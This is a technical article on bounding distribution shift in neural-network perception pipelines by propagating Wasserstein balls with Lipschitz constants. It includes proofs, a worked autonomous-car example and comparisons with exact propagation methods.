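# Propagating Wasserstein ambiguity sets through neural networks with Lipschitz bounds

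## Distribution shift, Wasserstein balls and Lipschitz constants

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a machine-learning system and the data it receives in use. A neural network that locates a car from camera images may do well on pictures of dry roads at noon but badly on pictures taken at dusk or in rain. One way to extend a test result to new conditions uses only two numbers. The first is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the test images and the new images, taken as distributions. The second is the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the network can stretch the distance between any two images. Their product is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the corresponding output distributions.

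A Wasserstein ball, or ambiguity set, is the set of all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of a reference distribution. Ambiguity sets come from distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that perform well under the worst distribution in a set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces that approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Control engineers now propagate such sets through models of moving systems. For example, *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) describes a motion planner that enlarges a Wasserstein ball at each time step using a Lipschitz constant. The method takes much less computation than a more general alternative but may produce conservatively large balls, and the same trade-off arises with neural networks.

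### A pipeline and its test data

An autonomous vehicle's camera or other sensor produces a reading, which a perception network uses to estimate the vehicle's state, such as "0.4 m left of the lane centre". A planner, which simple systems omit, chooses a path from that estimate, and a controller converts the path into steering and throttle. The vehicle moves, and the loop repeats from the new position. The planner and controller receive the estimate, not the sensor reading, so an error in the estimate directly affects how the vehicle moves.

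Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, studied such a loop around TaxiNet, a network that Boeing uses in an experimental system for keeping aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly on 91.25% of the bright test images and 53.87% of the dark ones. The types of error also changed. When the aircraft was slightly off the centreline and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet classified 475 bright images correctly and misclassified 39 as showing an aircraft on the centreline but turned. It classified 125 dark images correctly and made the same error on 765.

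Watson and colleagues then put these error frequencies into a model of the whole loop. They assumed that the aircraft starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9, and computed the worst-case probability that it strays too far within 40 time steps. This was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 0.307, which is too high for bright light and too low for the dark.

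Some distribution shifts do no harm. In *Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Autonomous Racing*, Sobolewski, Mao and colleagues (2025) corrupted the camera images of a simulated racing car whose network maps images directly to steering and throttle. The car's root-mean-square distance from the centre of the track was 1.545 m on clean images. Darkening raised it to 3.062 m, rain to 2.257 m and snow to 2.118 m. Salt-and-pepper noise left it almost unchanged at 1.571 m, and fog lowered it to 1.135 m. A guarantee that covers every shift of a given size has to allow for the worst of them, so it will look pessimistic for many of the shifts that actually occur.

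Test results can fail to transfer because a failure rate of 1% is an average over the tested distribution, P, and by itself puts no limit on the failure rate under a deployment distribution, Q. We could limit the failure rate under Q if we also knew how close Q is to P and how much the network's output can vary between nearby images. Watson and colleagues avoid the problem by collecting a separate dataset for each lighting condition, but this works only for conditions that somebody has thought to photograph. The Wasserstein approach tries to cover other conditions too, provided their distributions are close enough to P.

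### Pushforwards, couplings and the Wasserstein distance

If the input x of a function f is random with distribution P, then the output f(x) is also random, and its distribution is called the pushforward of P, written f#P. The probability of a set of outputs under f#P is the probability under P of the inputs that f maps into that set. For example, if P puts half its mass on 0.2 and half on 0.6, and f(x) = 3x, then f#P puts half on 0.6 and half on 1.8. For a network and a finite test set, we compute the pushforward by running the network on every test image and giving each output equal weight.

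A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution whose marginals are P and Q. Kuhn and colleagues compare P and Q to piles of sand and a coupling to a plan for reshaping one pile into the other. Suppose P puts half its mass on 0 and half on 1, and Q puts half on 0.1 and half on 1.1. One coupling sends 0 to 0.1 and 1 to 1.1, which moves all the mass a distance of 0.1. Another sends 0 to 1.1 and 1 to 0.1, which moves the mass an average distance of 1, farther than necessary.

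The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. For a finite order p of at least 1, with d(x, y) for the distance between two points,

W_p(P, Q) = the minimum, over all couplings, of (average of d(x, y)^p)^(1/p).

In the example, W_1 is 0.1. For infinite p, we use the largest distance in the plan instead of the average, ignoring moves that carry no mass, and W_∞ is the smallest value of this largest distance over all plans. It is also 0.1 here, because the better plan moves all the mass the same distance.

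The order p matters when a small share of the mass moves much further than the rest. Let P put all its mass on 0, and let Q put 99% on 0 and 1% on 10. Only one coupling exists, since all of P's mass starts at 0. The average move is 0.01 × 10, so W_1 is 0.1. The average squared move is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so W_2 is 1. The largest move is 10, so W_∞ is 10. W_p never falls as p rises, so for a given centre and radius the W_∞ ball lies inside the W_2 ball, which lies inside the W_1 ball.

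The ambiguity set with centre P and radius r contains every Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ r. Aolaritei, Lanzetti and Dörfler (2023), in *Capture, Propagate, and Control Distributional Uncertainty*, read the radius as a transport budget: the set holds every distribution that one can reach from P without overspending. Take W_2, a centre with all its mass at 0, and a radius of 0.5. The ball then contains a point mass at 0.5, and also a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.25. It even contains the distribution that leaves 99% of the mass at 0 and moves 1% to 5. All three use up the budget exactly. (Aolaritei and colleagues state the budget without taking the root, so with squared distances their 0.25 is a W_2 radius of 0.5.)

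### Why Wasserstein balls

Some ambiguity sets used before Wasserstein balls contain all distributions with a given mean and covariance, but, as Kuhn and colleagues note, very different distributions can share both. Others are balls in a divergence, which compares the probabilities two distributions assign to the same points. The best-known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to P's.

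That logarithm becomes infinite wherever Q has mass and P has none. A Kullback–Leibler ball around a set of a thousand test images therefore contains only reweightings of those images, however large the radius. It excludes any distribution that gives probability to even a slightly darker copy of one of them. This nearly rules out using such balls to model distribution shift in images, because a deployed camera will almost never reproduce a test image pixel for pixel.

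Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under P and Q, stays finite but has a related defect, because it cannot distinguish small shifts from large ones when P and Q do not overlap. If every test image is made one grey level brighter and no new image matches an old one, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. It is also 1 if white noise replaces every image.

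Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, give an example in which the Kullback–Leibler divergence ranks two candidate distributions in the wrong order. The distributions are histograms of a picture's 256 grey levels. An imperfect device has recorded the picture with too little contrast. One candidate is the histogram of the actual picture, and the other is the histogram of a pathological version too dark to show much detail. Measured from the recorded histogram, the divergence is 5.05 for the actual picture and 2.33 for the dark one, so any divergence ball wide enough to include the truth also includes the pathological case. W_1 reverses the order, with 30.7 for the actual picture and 84.0 for the dark one. This is because the Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart grey levels are, so that level 100 is nearer to 101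 than to 200, while the divergence only compares the histograms one level at a time.

The Wasserstein distance also works with the Lipschitz constant because, unlike a divergence, it is built from distances between inputs. Multiplying the distance between two inputs by the Lipschitz constant gives an upper bound on the change in the network's output.

### Rare large moves

Even when the Wasserstein radius is small, some inputs can move a long way. Let the centre P put all its mass on 0. For any t ≥ 1, let Q keep a share 1 − 1/t of the mass there and put the remaining 1/t at distance t × r. The average move is (1/t) × (t × r) = r, so Q is in the W_1 ball of radius r around P. With r = 0.5, Q can move all the mass by 0.5, a tenth of it by 5, or a hundredth of it by 50.

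*Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport* (Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2022) presents this as a strength, because the ball covers extreme events while limiting how probable they can be. Under any transport plan within a W_1 budget of r, at most a share r/D of the mass can move a distance D or more. Covering extreme events lets a safety argument account for the occasional blinded camera, but it also means that no positive radius, however small, excludes one.

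For a fixed radius r, a Wasserstein ball of higher order limits large shifts more strictly. In a W_1 ball, at most 1/t of the probability mass can move a distance of t × r, for t > 1. In a W_2 ball this share falls to 1/t², and in a W_∞ ball no mass can move further than r.

### Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

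holds for every pair of inputs x and y. The double bars stand for length, usually the Euclidean kind. The function f(x) = 3x has L = 3. If the inequality has to hold over the whole input space, the constant is global. If both inputs must lie in a stated region, it is local to that region, and it can be far smaller.

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), shows how much a global Lipschitz constant can exceed a local one. Its global constant is 0.25, the maximum slope, which it reaches at x = 0. Between x = 4 and x = 6 the curve is nearly flat and the local constant is about 0.018, so the global constant overstates the function's sensitivity there by a factor of about fourteen.

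But the local constant holds only while both inputs stay between 4 and 6, and a W_1 ball centred on 5 allows a little mass to move as far as −2. Between 5 and −2, the output changes by about 0.125 per unit of distance, seven times the local constant. An intermediate constant, the anchored slope, covers this case. It is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance when one input lies in the support of the ball's centre (the points where the centre has its mass) and the other lies anywhere. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (2025) calculates an anchored slope of 0.13 for the sigmoid with the centre at 5, about half the global constant.

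*Bounds for Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2025) points out that any fully connected or convolutional network has a finite Lipschitz constant if its activation functions do, and the common ones do. Finding the constant is harder than showing that it is finite. A Lipschitz bound is a proven upper limit on the constant. Testing pairs of inputs gives only a lower bound, because the steepest pair may not be among them. For example, testing the sigmoid only at inputs 4 and 6 gives about 0.008, although its Lipschitz constant is 0.25.

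### A running example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A car's camera produces greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, with each pixel valued from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so an image is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The largest Euclidean distance between two images is √4,096 = 64, for example between an all-black image and an all-white one. The network outputs the car's lateral offset from the lane centre, clipped to ±1.75 m, so the outputs span 3.5 m.

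The input radius r is 0.5. How to choose this radius is a separate problem. If every pixel brightens by the same amount, the image moves by 64 times that amount. A distance of 0.5 therefore means that each pixel brightens by about 0.0078, or 2 grey levels out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. If every image brightens by this amount and no pixel saturates, then W_1, W_2 and W_∞ between the original and brightened distributions all equal 0.5.

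The same budget also allows larger changes to fewer images. For each change, the table shows the share of images that can undergo it while the rest stay unchanged.

| Change to an image | Distance moved | Share within a W_1 radius of 0.5 | Share within a W_2 radius of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels brighten by 2 grey levels | about 0.5 | all | all |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |
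| An 8 by 8 patch turns from black to white | 8 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 256 |
| The whole image turns from black to white | 64 | 1 in 128 | 1 in 16,384 |

A W_∞ ball of the same radius permits only the change in the top row. Even at this small radius, a W_1 ball allows the camera to blank out for one frame in 128, or about once every four seconds at 30 frames a second.

The radius is still small compared with real changes in lighting. Halving the brightness of a uniform mid-grey image moves it by 16, or 32 times the radius. Euclidean distance between pixel values is also a crude measure of which changes matter on a road. If an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every pixel flips and the image moves the full 64, although a person would call the two pictures the same.

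Output distance is measured in metres, and so is the output radius ρ, the radius of a ball around the tested outputs that contains the distribution of outputs in deployment. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore in metres per unit of image distance. Two offsets can never differ by more than 3.5 m, so a bound with ρ above 3.5 m is vacuous, because the ball contains every distribution of outputs the network could produce.

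## The propagation bound, its proof and its slack

If f has Lipschitz constant L, then for any two input distributions P and Q and any order p

W_p(f#P, f#Q) ≤ L × W_p(P, Q).

Suppose, for illustration, that the network in the running example has L = 0.2 m per unit of image distance. Since W_p(P, Q) is at most 0.5, the distribution of outputs in deployment is within 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 m of the distribution of tested outputs in W_p.

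### The proof

The proof starts with an optimal coupling of P and Q, a plan for moving the mass of P onto Q that attains the Wasserstein distance between them. Ernst, Pichler and Sprungk (2020) note in *Wasserstein Sensitivity of Risk and Uncertainty Propagation* that an optimal coupling always exists when the input space is complete and separable, as Euclidean space is. The plan consists of pairs (x, y), where some mass moves from x to y.

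Next, we apply f to both points in every pair, so that (x, y) becomes (f(x), f(y)). The starting points now have distribution f#P and the end points have distribution f#Q, so the new pairs form a coupling of the two output distributions.

The last step is to bound the transport cost of the new plan. By the definition of L, the distance from f(x) to f(y) is at most L‖x − y‖. Its p-th power is at most L^p × ‖x − y‖^p, so the p-th root of the average is at most L × W_p(P, Q). The optimal plan between f#P and f#Q has a transport cost no greater than that of the new plan, which proves the inequality. For infinite p, the same argument works with the largest distance moved in place of the average.

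For example, let f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1), which is flat up to 0.5 and then rises with slope 2, so L = 2. Take the earlier pair of distributions, with P split equally between 0 and 1 and Q between 0.1 and 1.1. Their W_1 distance is 0.1, so the bound is 0.2. The function maps both 0 and 0.1 to 0, 1 to 1, and 1.1 to 1.2. Half the mass therefore does not move and the other half moves by 0.2, so the output distance is 0.1, half the bound. The W_∞ distance depends only on the largest move, so the output distance is 0.2 and the bound is exact.

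The argument uses only the Lipschitz constant L of f, and it works between any two metric spaces. Ernst and colleagues needed that generality because their f maps the random coefficients of a differential equation to its solution. They also prove a total variation bound that requires no Lipschitz constant, because applying the same map to two distributions never increases the total variation distance between them. This bound is of little use for images because that distance is usually already at its maximum.

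### From two distributions to a ball

The inequality holds with the same L for every Q in the ball of radius r around P. The image of that ball therefore lies inside the ball of radius Lr around f#P, so we can take the output radius to be ρ = Lr. Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues (2018) proved this inclusion for W_1 in *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* and applied it to neural networks. *Bounds for Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* proves it for any finite p when the output is a single number, such as the lateral offset.

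Using the result requires computing the new centre, f#P, and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L. For a finite test set, computing f#P means running the network once on each image. Any upper bound on L is valid, but one larger than L makes the output ball larger than necessary, and it is difficult to find a bound that is not far too large.

In the running example, we can tell in advance which values of L would be useful. No two images are more than 64 apart, so if the network ever outputs both −1.75 m and 1.75 m, L is at least 3.5/64, or about 0.055. The output radius is then at least 0.027 m. A Lipschitz bound of 7 or more gives an output radius of at least 3.5 m, which is vacuous.

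The deployed network may differ slightly from the tested one, for example because engineers have rounded its weights to fit the car's hardware. *Multiscaling in Wasserstein Spaces* (2025) states that if two maps receive the same inputs, the Wasserstein distance between their output distributions is at most the p-th root of the average p-th power of the gap between their outputs. Suppose the rounded network also has L = 0.2 and its outputs differ from the original's by 0.02 m on average over the test images. By the triangle inequality, the rounded network's outputs in deployment are within a W_1 distance of 0.12 m of the original's tested outputs, with 0.02 m for the rounding and 0.1 m for the shift.

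### Matching norms, units and orders

The Lipschitz constant L depends on the norms used for the inputs and outputs, which must be the same norms used to define the two balls. For example, the function that returns the average brightness of a 64 by 64 image has a Lipschitz constant of 1/64 in the Euclidean norm and 1 in the maximum norm, which measures the largest change in any one pixel.

Brightening every pixel by 2 grey levels moves the image by 0.5 in the Euclidean norm and by 0.0078 in the maximum norm. Either norm gives the right change in average brightness if the Lipschitz constant and the radius both use it, since 0.5 × 1/64 and 0.0078 × 1 are both 0.0078. Combining the Euclidean constant with the maximum-norm radius gives 0.00012, which is 64 times too small, and a safety argument built on it would be false. Multiplying a Euclidean Lipschitz constant by 64 makes it safe to use with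 a maximum-norm radius, because the Euclidean length of a change to such an image is at most 64 times the largest change in a pixel.

Mismatched units cause the same kind of error. Many networks standardise their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, this multiplies distances by 4, so a network with Lipschitz constant 0.05 on standardised images has constant 0.2 on the original ones.

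The choice of distance matters again if we want to keep track of the correct answers. The distribution f#P describes the network's estimates but doesn't match them to the true offsets. Cranko and colleagues attach a label to each input and define the distance between two labelled inputs as the distance between the inputs plus κ times the distance between the labels. The combined map applies the network to the input and leaves the label unchanged. If the output distance gives the labels weight γ, the Lipschitz constant of this map is the larger of L and γ/κ. They set γ = κL, which makes the constant L. For the car, L = 0.2 and γ = 1 give κ = 5, so changing a true offset by 1 m uses as much of the input budget as moving an image by 5.

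The order p stays the same from input to output. A W_2 output radius is also a valid W_1 radius, but converting a W_1 radius to a W_2 radius can make it much larger. Offsets differ by at most 3.5 m, so the squared length of any move is at most 3.5 m times its length, and W_2 is at most √(3.5 m × W_1). A W_1 radius of 0.1 m therefore becomes a W_2 radius of 0.59 m.

### Radii stated in squared distance

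If we state the radius in squared distance, the factor is L², not L. Aolaritei and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 2x and a centre with all its mass at 0. If the input ball has radius ε in squared distance, its image is a ball of radius 4ε. The W_2 radius only doubles, from √ε to 2√ε.

With ε = 0.25, the input ball contains the point mass at 0.5, which f sends to the point mass at 1. The correct output radius in squared distance is 1, so the output ball just includes this point mass. Multiplying ε by L instead of L² gives a squared radius of 0.5, or a distance of about 0.71, so the ball excludes a distribution that can occur. When L is below 1, the same mistake gives a valid bound that is looser than necessary. With L = 0.2, the correct squared radius is 0.01, or a distance of 0.1 m, while the mistaken one is 0.05, or 0.22 m.

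The mistake is easy to make. In their companion paper on linear systems, Aolaritei and colleagues give the same example with the plain distance |x₁ − x₂|, for which the correct factor is 2, but argue that the factor should be 4. For general p, a radius stated as an average p-th power grows by a factor of L^p.

### Modules with random outputs

So far f has been a fixed function, but real modules often add noise. Suppose the output is f(x) + n, where the noise n is independent of x and has the same distribution in testing and deployment. In the proof, we can add the same value of n to f(x) and f(y). It cancels in the difference, so the output radius is still Lr.

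If the noise distribution is also uncertain, and known only to lie within a W_p ball of radius s, the output radius is Lr + s. Aolaritei and colleagues prove this by changing the signal distribution while keeping the noise fixed, then changing the noise, and adding the two distances by the triangle inequality. With Lr = 0.1 m and s = 0.05 m, the total is 0.15 m. Radii given as squared distances must be converted to distances before they are added, so 0.04 and 0.09 combine to (0.2 + 0.3)² = 0.25, almost twice their sum.

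The sum can be larger than necessary. In an example from Aolaritei and colleagues, the signal is always 1, and the noise is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, so the output is 1.9 or 2.1. If the signal has a W_1 radius of 0.1 and the noise distribution is known exactly, the output ball has radius 0.1 and contains the point mass at 2. But no change to the signal can produce that point mass, because adding independent noise with two possible values always produces at least two possible outputs.

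Sensor noise enters before the network, so its radius s adds to the input radius r instead, and the output radius becomes L(r + s). Aolaritei and colleagues' companion paper proves that n independent copies of a noise variable with W_2 radius u have a joint W_2 radius of u√n. The proof is for noise over successive time steps, but the result applies equally to pixels, so it gives s for the whole image if the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels. If u is 0.002 per pixel, about half a grey level, then s is 0.002 × 64 = 0.128. With L = 0.2, this adds 0.026 m to the output radius.

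The noise can also change how strongly the module responds. For example, an amplifier might multiply its input by 1 nine times in ten and by 3 the rest of the time. Its worst-case Lipschitz constant is 3, but giving x and y the same random multiplier and averaging yields a smaller propagation factor for finite p. This factor is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the random Lipschitz constant. It is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for W_1 and the square root of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9, about 1.34, for W_2. It reaches 3 only for W_∞. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (Buhai, 2026) lists a result of this kind among the standard facts about Wasserstein distances. Such a result can also handle a camera whose noise increases in the dark, which the result for independent additive noise does not cover.

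Aolaritei and colleagues treat the case in which the distribution of the multiplier is uncertain too. For a signal with W_2 radius r and a multiplier with W_2 radius s, the output radius is

r × (root-mean-square multiplier) + s × (root-mean-square signal) + r × s.

The middle term grows with the size of the signal because an error in the multiplier changes a large signal more than a small one. If the signal has root-mean-square size 0.4 m and radius 0.1 m, and the amplifier's multiplier has radius 0.05, the output radius is 0.134 + 0.02 + 0.005, or about 0.16 m.

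### Slack that remains when L is exact

Even if we know L exactly, the output ball usually contains distributions that the module cannot produce. One reason is that outputs have a limited range. *Bounds for Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* gives the example of f(x) = sin(x₁), for which L = 1, with an input radius of 3. The output ball also has radius 3, so it contains the distribution of sin(x₁) + 3, whose values lie between 2 and 4, even though a sine never exceeds 1. When we know the range, we can easily remove this kind of slack. In the running example, we can discard from the output ball every distribution that gives probability to offsets beyond ±1.75 m.

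The bound can also be loose because the best transport plan for the inputs may be a poor plan for the outputs. Let f(x) = |x|, so that L = 1. Let P put half its mass on −1 and half on 2, and let Q put half on −2 and half on 1. The best input plan moves −1 to −2 and 2 to 1, so W_1 is 1. Pushed through f, this plan moves 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, so the average distance moved is still 1. But both output distributions put half their mass on 1 and half on 2, so the distance between them is 0. Such coincidences are common in perception networks, since a very large number of different images share the same lateral offset.

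When there are several outputs, f may also stretch some directions more than others. Aolaritei and colleagues use a diagonal matrix with entries n, 0, …, 0, which multiplies the first coordinate by n and sets the rest to 0, so L = n. With n = 3, three coordinates, a centre with all its mass at the origin, and a W_1 radius of 0.5, the true image consists of the distributions on the first axis whose average distance from the origin is at most 1.5. The output ball also has radius 1.5, but it allows movement in every direction. It contains, for example, the point mass at (0, 1.5, 0), even though the second output is always 0.

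Here we can remove the slack by applying the propagation inequality to each output separately. The three outputs have Lipschitz constants 3, 0 and 0, so their radii are 1.5, 0 and 0. This works less well when the direction of greatest stretching runs diagonally across several outputs, because each then has a large constant.

A network with a single output has no unused directions, and for a linear function with a single output the image of the ball is exactly the ball of radius Lr. *Bounds for Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* partly extends this to functions that are linear in some of their inputs, for which the image contains a ball whose radius is proportional to the norm of those inputs' coefficients. For f(x) = sin(x₁) + 0.5x₂, the image of a ball of radius r lies between balls of radius 0.5r and 1.12r, so the Lipschitz bound is at most 2.24 times too large. Networks are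 rarely linear in any of their inputs, and the argument gives no inner ball for those that aren't.

### Exact propagation

Aolaritei and colleagues avoid much of this slack by changing how the output ball measures distance. They start from the identity that the Wasserstein distance between f#P and f#Q equals the cost of moving P onto Q when a move from x to y costs ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ instead of ‖x − y‖.

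The proof of the propagation inequality already shows half of this, since pushing an input plan through f gives an output plan of the same cost. The other half is that every output plan comes from some input plan. Given an output plan that moves mass from u to v, we divide the mass at u among the inputs that f sends to u, in proportion to their mass under P, and do the same at v with Q. This gives a plan from P to Q whose image under f is the original output plan. Replacing ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ by its upper bound L‖x − y‖ then gives the propagation inequality again, so the slack comes from this replacement.

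If f is bijective, meaning that each output comes from exactly one input, the image of a ball is exactly another ball. It has the same radius r and is centred at f#P, but the distance between two outputs is measured as the distance between the inputs that produced them. For example, f(x) = x³ is bijective but has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it gets steeper without limit. Let r = 0.5. If the original ball is centred on a point mass at 0, the point masses in its image range from −0.125 to 0.125. If it is centred on a point mass at 10, which f maps to 1,000, they range from 857 to 1,158. The spread of the exact image therefore depends on how steep f is near the centre, whereas a bound based on a single L gives the same radius for every centre.

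A linear map, given by a matrix A, does not have to be bijective. For these maps Aolaritei and colleagues measure the distance between two outputs with the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of A, which turns a change in the output into the shortest change in the input that produces it. The image of the input ball always lies in the ball of radius r under this distance. The two are equal if A can produce every point of the output space. (The input cost has to depend only on the difference between two points, and must not fall when we add a perpendicular component to that difference. Powers of the Euclidean distance meet both conditions.)

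Consider a matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 0.5, with the centre at the origin and r = 0.5. The point masses in the exact ball fill an ellipse that extends 1.5 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. Those in the Lipschitz ball fill a disc of radius 1.5, which has six times the area.

The exact method can also do worse than the Lipschitz bound if A cannot produce every output. In an example from Aolaritei and colleagues, A keeps the first of two coordinates and replaces the second by 0. Its pseudoinverse ignores the second coordinate, so moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1) or (0, 1,000) has zero transport cost, and the ball contains the point masses at both points however small its radius. The Lipschitz ball limits movement in that direction. Projecting the distributions in the exact method's ball back onto the outputs that A can produce fixes the problem, and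 it recovers the exact image when the centre is at the origin.

The ordinary propagation inequality also gives Aolaritei and colleagues' outer ball if we measure each output change by the shortest input change that could cause it, because A then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Their theorem adds that this ball is exact when A can produce every output. Most of the gain comes from choosing an output distance that fits the map, which Lipschitz methods can also do.

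### Why a typical network gains little

The perception network in the running example maps 4,096 pixel values to one offset. It is not bijective, so the result used for x³ does not apply, and it has no pseudoinverse because it is not linear.

Aolaritei and colleagues have a further result for maps that send many inputs to the same output. In the running example, it requires choosing one representative image for each offset so that, for any two images, the representatives of their offsets are no farther apart than the images themselves. For a linear function with one output, the representatives can lie along the direction of steepest increase, and for the function that returns a vector's length, they can lie on any ray from the origin. In a network, however, the sets of images that share an offset are curved and irregular. The closest pair of images with offsets 0.1 m and 0.2 m may look nothing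 like the closest pair with offsets 0.2 m and 0.3 m, so in general no single choice works for every pair. Even if one did, checking it would mean searching over all pairs of images.

One of their results holds for every map. If we measure the distance between two images by the difference between the network's outputs, the network leaves the radius unchanged. But to set the input radius, we would then need to know how far the network's outputs shift in deployment, which is what we wanted to find out. With a Lipschitz constant, we can instead start from a distance between images that does not involve the network.

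*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* also describes the exact methods as numerically tractable only for linear systems. Instead, it approximates the centre of the input ball with a limited number of points and bounds the worst output distance over the ball.

### The case against Lipschitz propagation, and a reply

Aolaritei and colleagues call Lipschitz propagation a naive approach. They object that many functions are not Lipschitz, that the transport cost may not be a plain distance, and that the resulting balls can be much too large.

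The first objection matters little for ordinary networks because their Lipschitz constants are finite. Where it applies, no other method can supply a fixed factor either. Ernst and colleagues show this with the exponential function and a normal distribution of variance 1. Shifting the distribution by m gives a W_2 distance of m. After the exponential, the mean moves by 0.17 when m is 0.1 but by 31 when m is 3, so the output distance cannot stay within a fixed multiple of m. They also show that some functions without a Lipschitz constant still have a usable guarantee. The square root is infinitely steep at 0, but the square roots of two numbers differ by at most the square root of the difference between the numbers, so an input radius of 0.01 becomes an output radius of at most 0.1.

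The second objection is correct, but when the cost is the pth power of a distance, we only need to replace L with L^p.

The third is the serious one, and Aolaritei and colleagues measured its effect on a small planning problem. A linear system with two state variables had to reach a square target in ten steps with a probability of at least 90%, and only five samples of the noise were available for planning. A plan based on those samples alone did well on them but badly on new noise. Exact propagation of a Wasserstein ball produced plans that also reached the target under new noise, and their control cost was 8.5% higher with a squared radius of 0.1 and 14.9% higher with 0.3. Lipschitz propagation raised the cost by 29.3%. They do not say which radius that figure refers to, but it is about twice the larger of the two exact increases. Moving the ball's centre without changing its radius made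 the problem infeasible, probably because the system shrinks the noise to a tenth before it reaches the state, so the unchanged radius was far too large.

In the experiment, Lipschitz propagation was wasteful even in two dimensions, but the resulting plan was still feasible and safe. For a linear system with a known matrix, the exact method is clearly better. For a perception network, the Lipschitz bound has practical advantages. It is sound, because it includes every distribution that can occur. Once L is known, each new input radius requires only one multiplication. The output is an ordinary ball with a radius in metres, which the next module can take as its input.

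That last advantage matters when modules are chained. An exact output ball measures distance through the inverse of the module, so a second module has to work with a distance that depends on the first, and a third with one that depends on both. For nonlinear systems with noise at each step, Aolaritei and colleagues write that they cannot reproduce their linear results without using Lipschitz bounds. In a linear system, the state at any time is an explicit sum of contributions from the starting point and each step's noise, and their method propagates the whole sum at once. A nonlinear system has no such formula, so the uncertainty has to pass through one step at a time.

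## What an output radius says about failures

An output radius of 0.1 m is a distance between two distributions, but an engineer more often wants to know how large the average error could become, or how often the car could badly misjudge its position. We can derive limits on both from ρ. For now, let the output be the network's error (its estimate minus the true offset), so that the ball of radius ρ is centered on the distribution of errors seen in testing. A ball around the distribution of estimates is not enough, for the reason given under "Predictions and errors" below.

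### Average losses

A loss function assigns a cost to each output. If the loss has Lipschitz constant K, then for every distribution in the ball

mean loss ≤ mean loss in testing + K × ρ.

An optimal plan for moving the tested distribution onto the new one moves mass an average distance of at most ρ. Moving some mass a distance d changes its loss by at most K × d, so the mean loss changes by at most K × ρ. This is the easy half of Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. The other half is that the mean of some loss with K = 1 changes by W_1, or arbitrarily close to it. The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) uses the theorem to prove the bound for balls of any order p.

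The absolute error has K = 1. If it averages 0.1 m in testing and ρ is 0.1 m, it averages at most 0.2 m in deployment. A shift that enlarges every error by 0.1 m reaches this limit, so no better bound is possible here.

For other losses the bound can be loose, but Kuhn and colleagues prove that it is exact for W_1 balls if the loss is convex and the outputs can take any value. Their proof moves a small share q of the mass a distance ρ/q and lets q shrink towards zero, which is impossible if the outputs have a limited range. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) shows that the loss need not be convex. It is enough, for example, for the loss to keep rising at its steepest rate far away.

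If true offsets also lie within ±1.75 m, errors cannot exceed 3.5 m, and the steepest slope of the squared error is K = 7 m. A W_1 radius of 0.1 m then allows the mean squared error to rise by up to 0.7 m². If all tested errors are within 0.3 m, we can replace K with the anchored slope of the squared error, 3.8 m, which lowers the limit to 0.38 m². A W_2 ball of radius ρ = 0.1 m gives a much tighter limit. The root-mean-square error is the W_2 distance from the error distribution to a point mass at zero, so by the triangle inequality it rises by at most ρ. If it was 0.15 m in testing, it is at most 0.25 m in deployment, and the mean squared error is at most 0.0625 m².

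Safety requirements often concern the worst cases more than the overall average. Ernst and colleagues extend their results to coherent risk measures, which include the average over the worst share α of outcomes. For the absolute error, this average rises by at most ρ/α^(1/p), because the whole shift can be concentrated on that share. For the worst 1% of images and ρ = 0.1 m, the average can rise by at most 10 m for W_1 (a vacuous bound), 1 m for W_2 and 0.1 m for W_∞.

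### Failure probabilities

Suppose that an error of 1 m or more counts as a failure. The mean-loss bound does not apply directly, because a loss of 1 for failures and 0 otherwise jumps at 1 m and has no finite Lipschitz constant. But if every tested error lies at least δ from the unsafe set, then any mass that ends up there must have moved at least δ. If that mass is a share s of the total, the average p-th power of the distance moved is at least s × δ^p. It is also at most ρ^p, so

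failure probability ≤ (ρ/δ)^p.

If all tested errors are within 0.3 m, δ is 0.7 m. With ρ = 0.1 m, the failure probability is at most 14% for a W_1 ball and 2% for a W_2 ball. For a W_∞ ball it is zero, because no error can grow by more than 0.1 m.

A more careful proof would not lower the 14% if the tested errors are all exactly 0.3 m, because the W_1 ball then contains a distribution in which one error in seven has grown to 1 m. With L = 0.2 m per unit of image distance, a seventh of the images would have to move by at least 3.5 to produce this distribution. Brightening them by 14 grey levels, for example, would move them that far and use up the input radius of 0.5. The network would also have to respond to that change as steeply as L allows.

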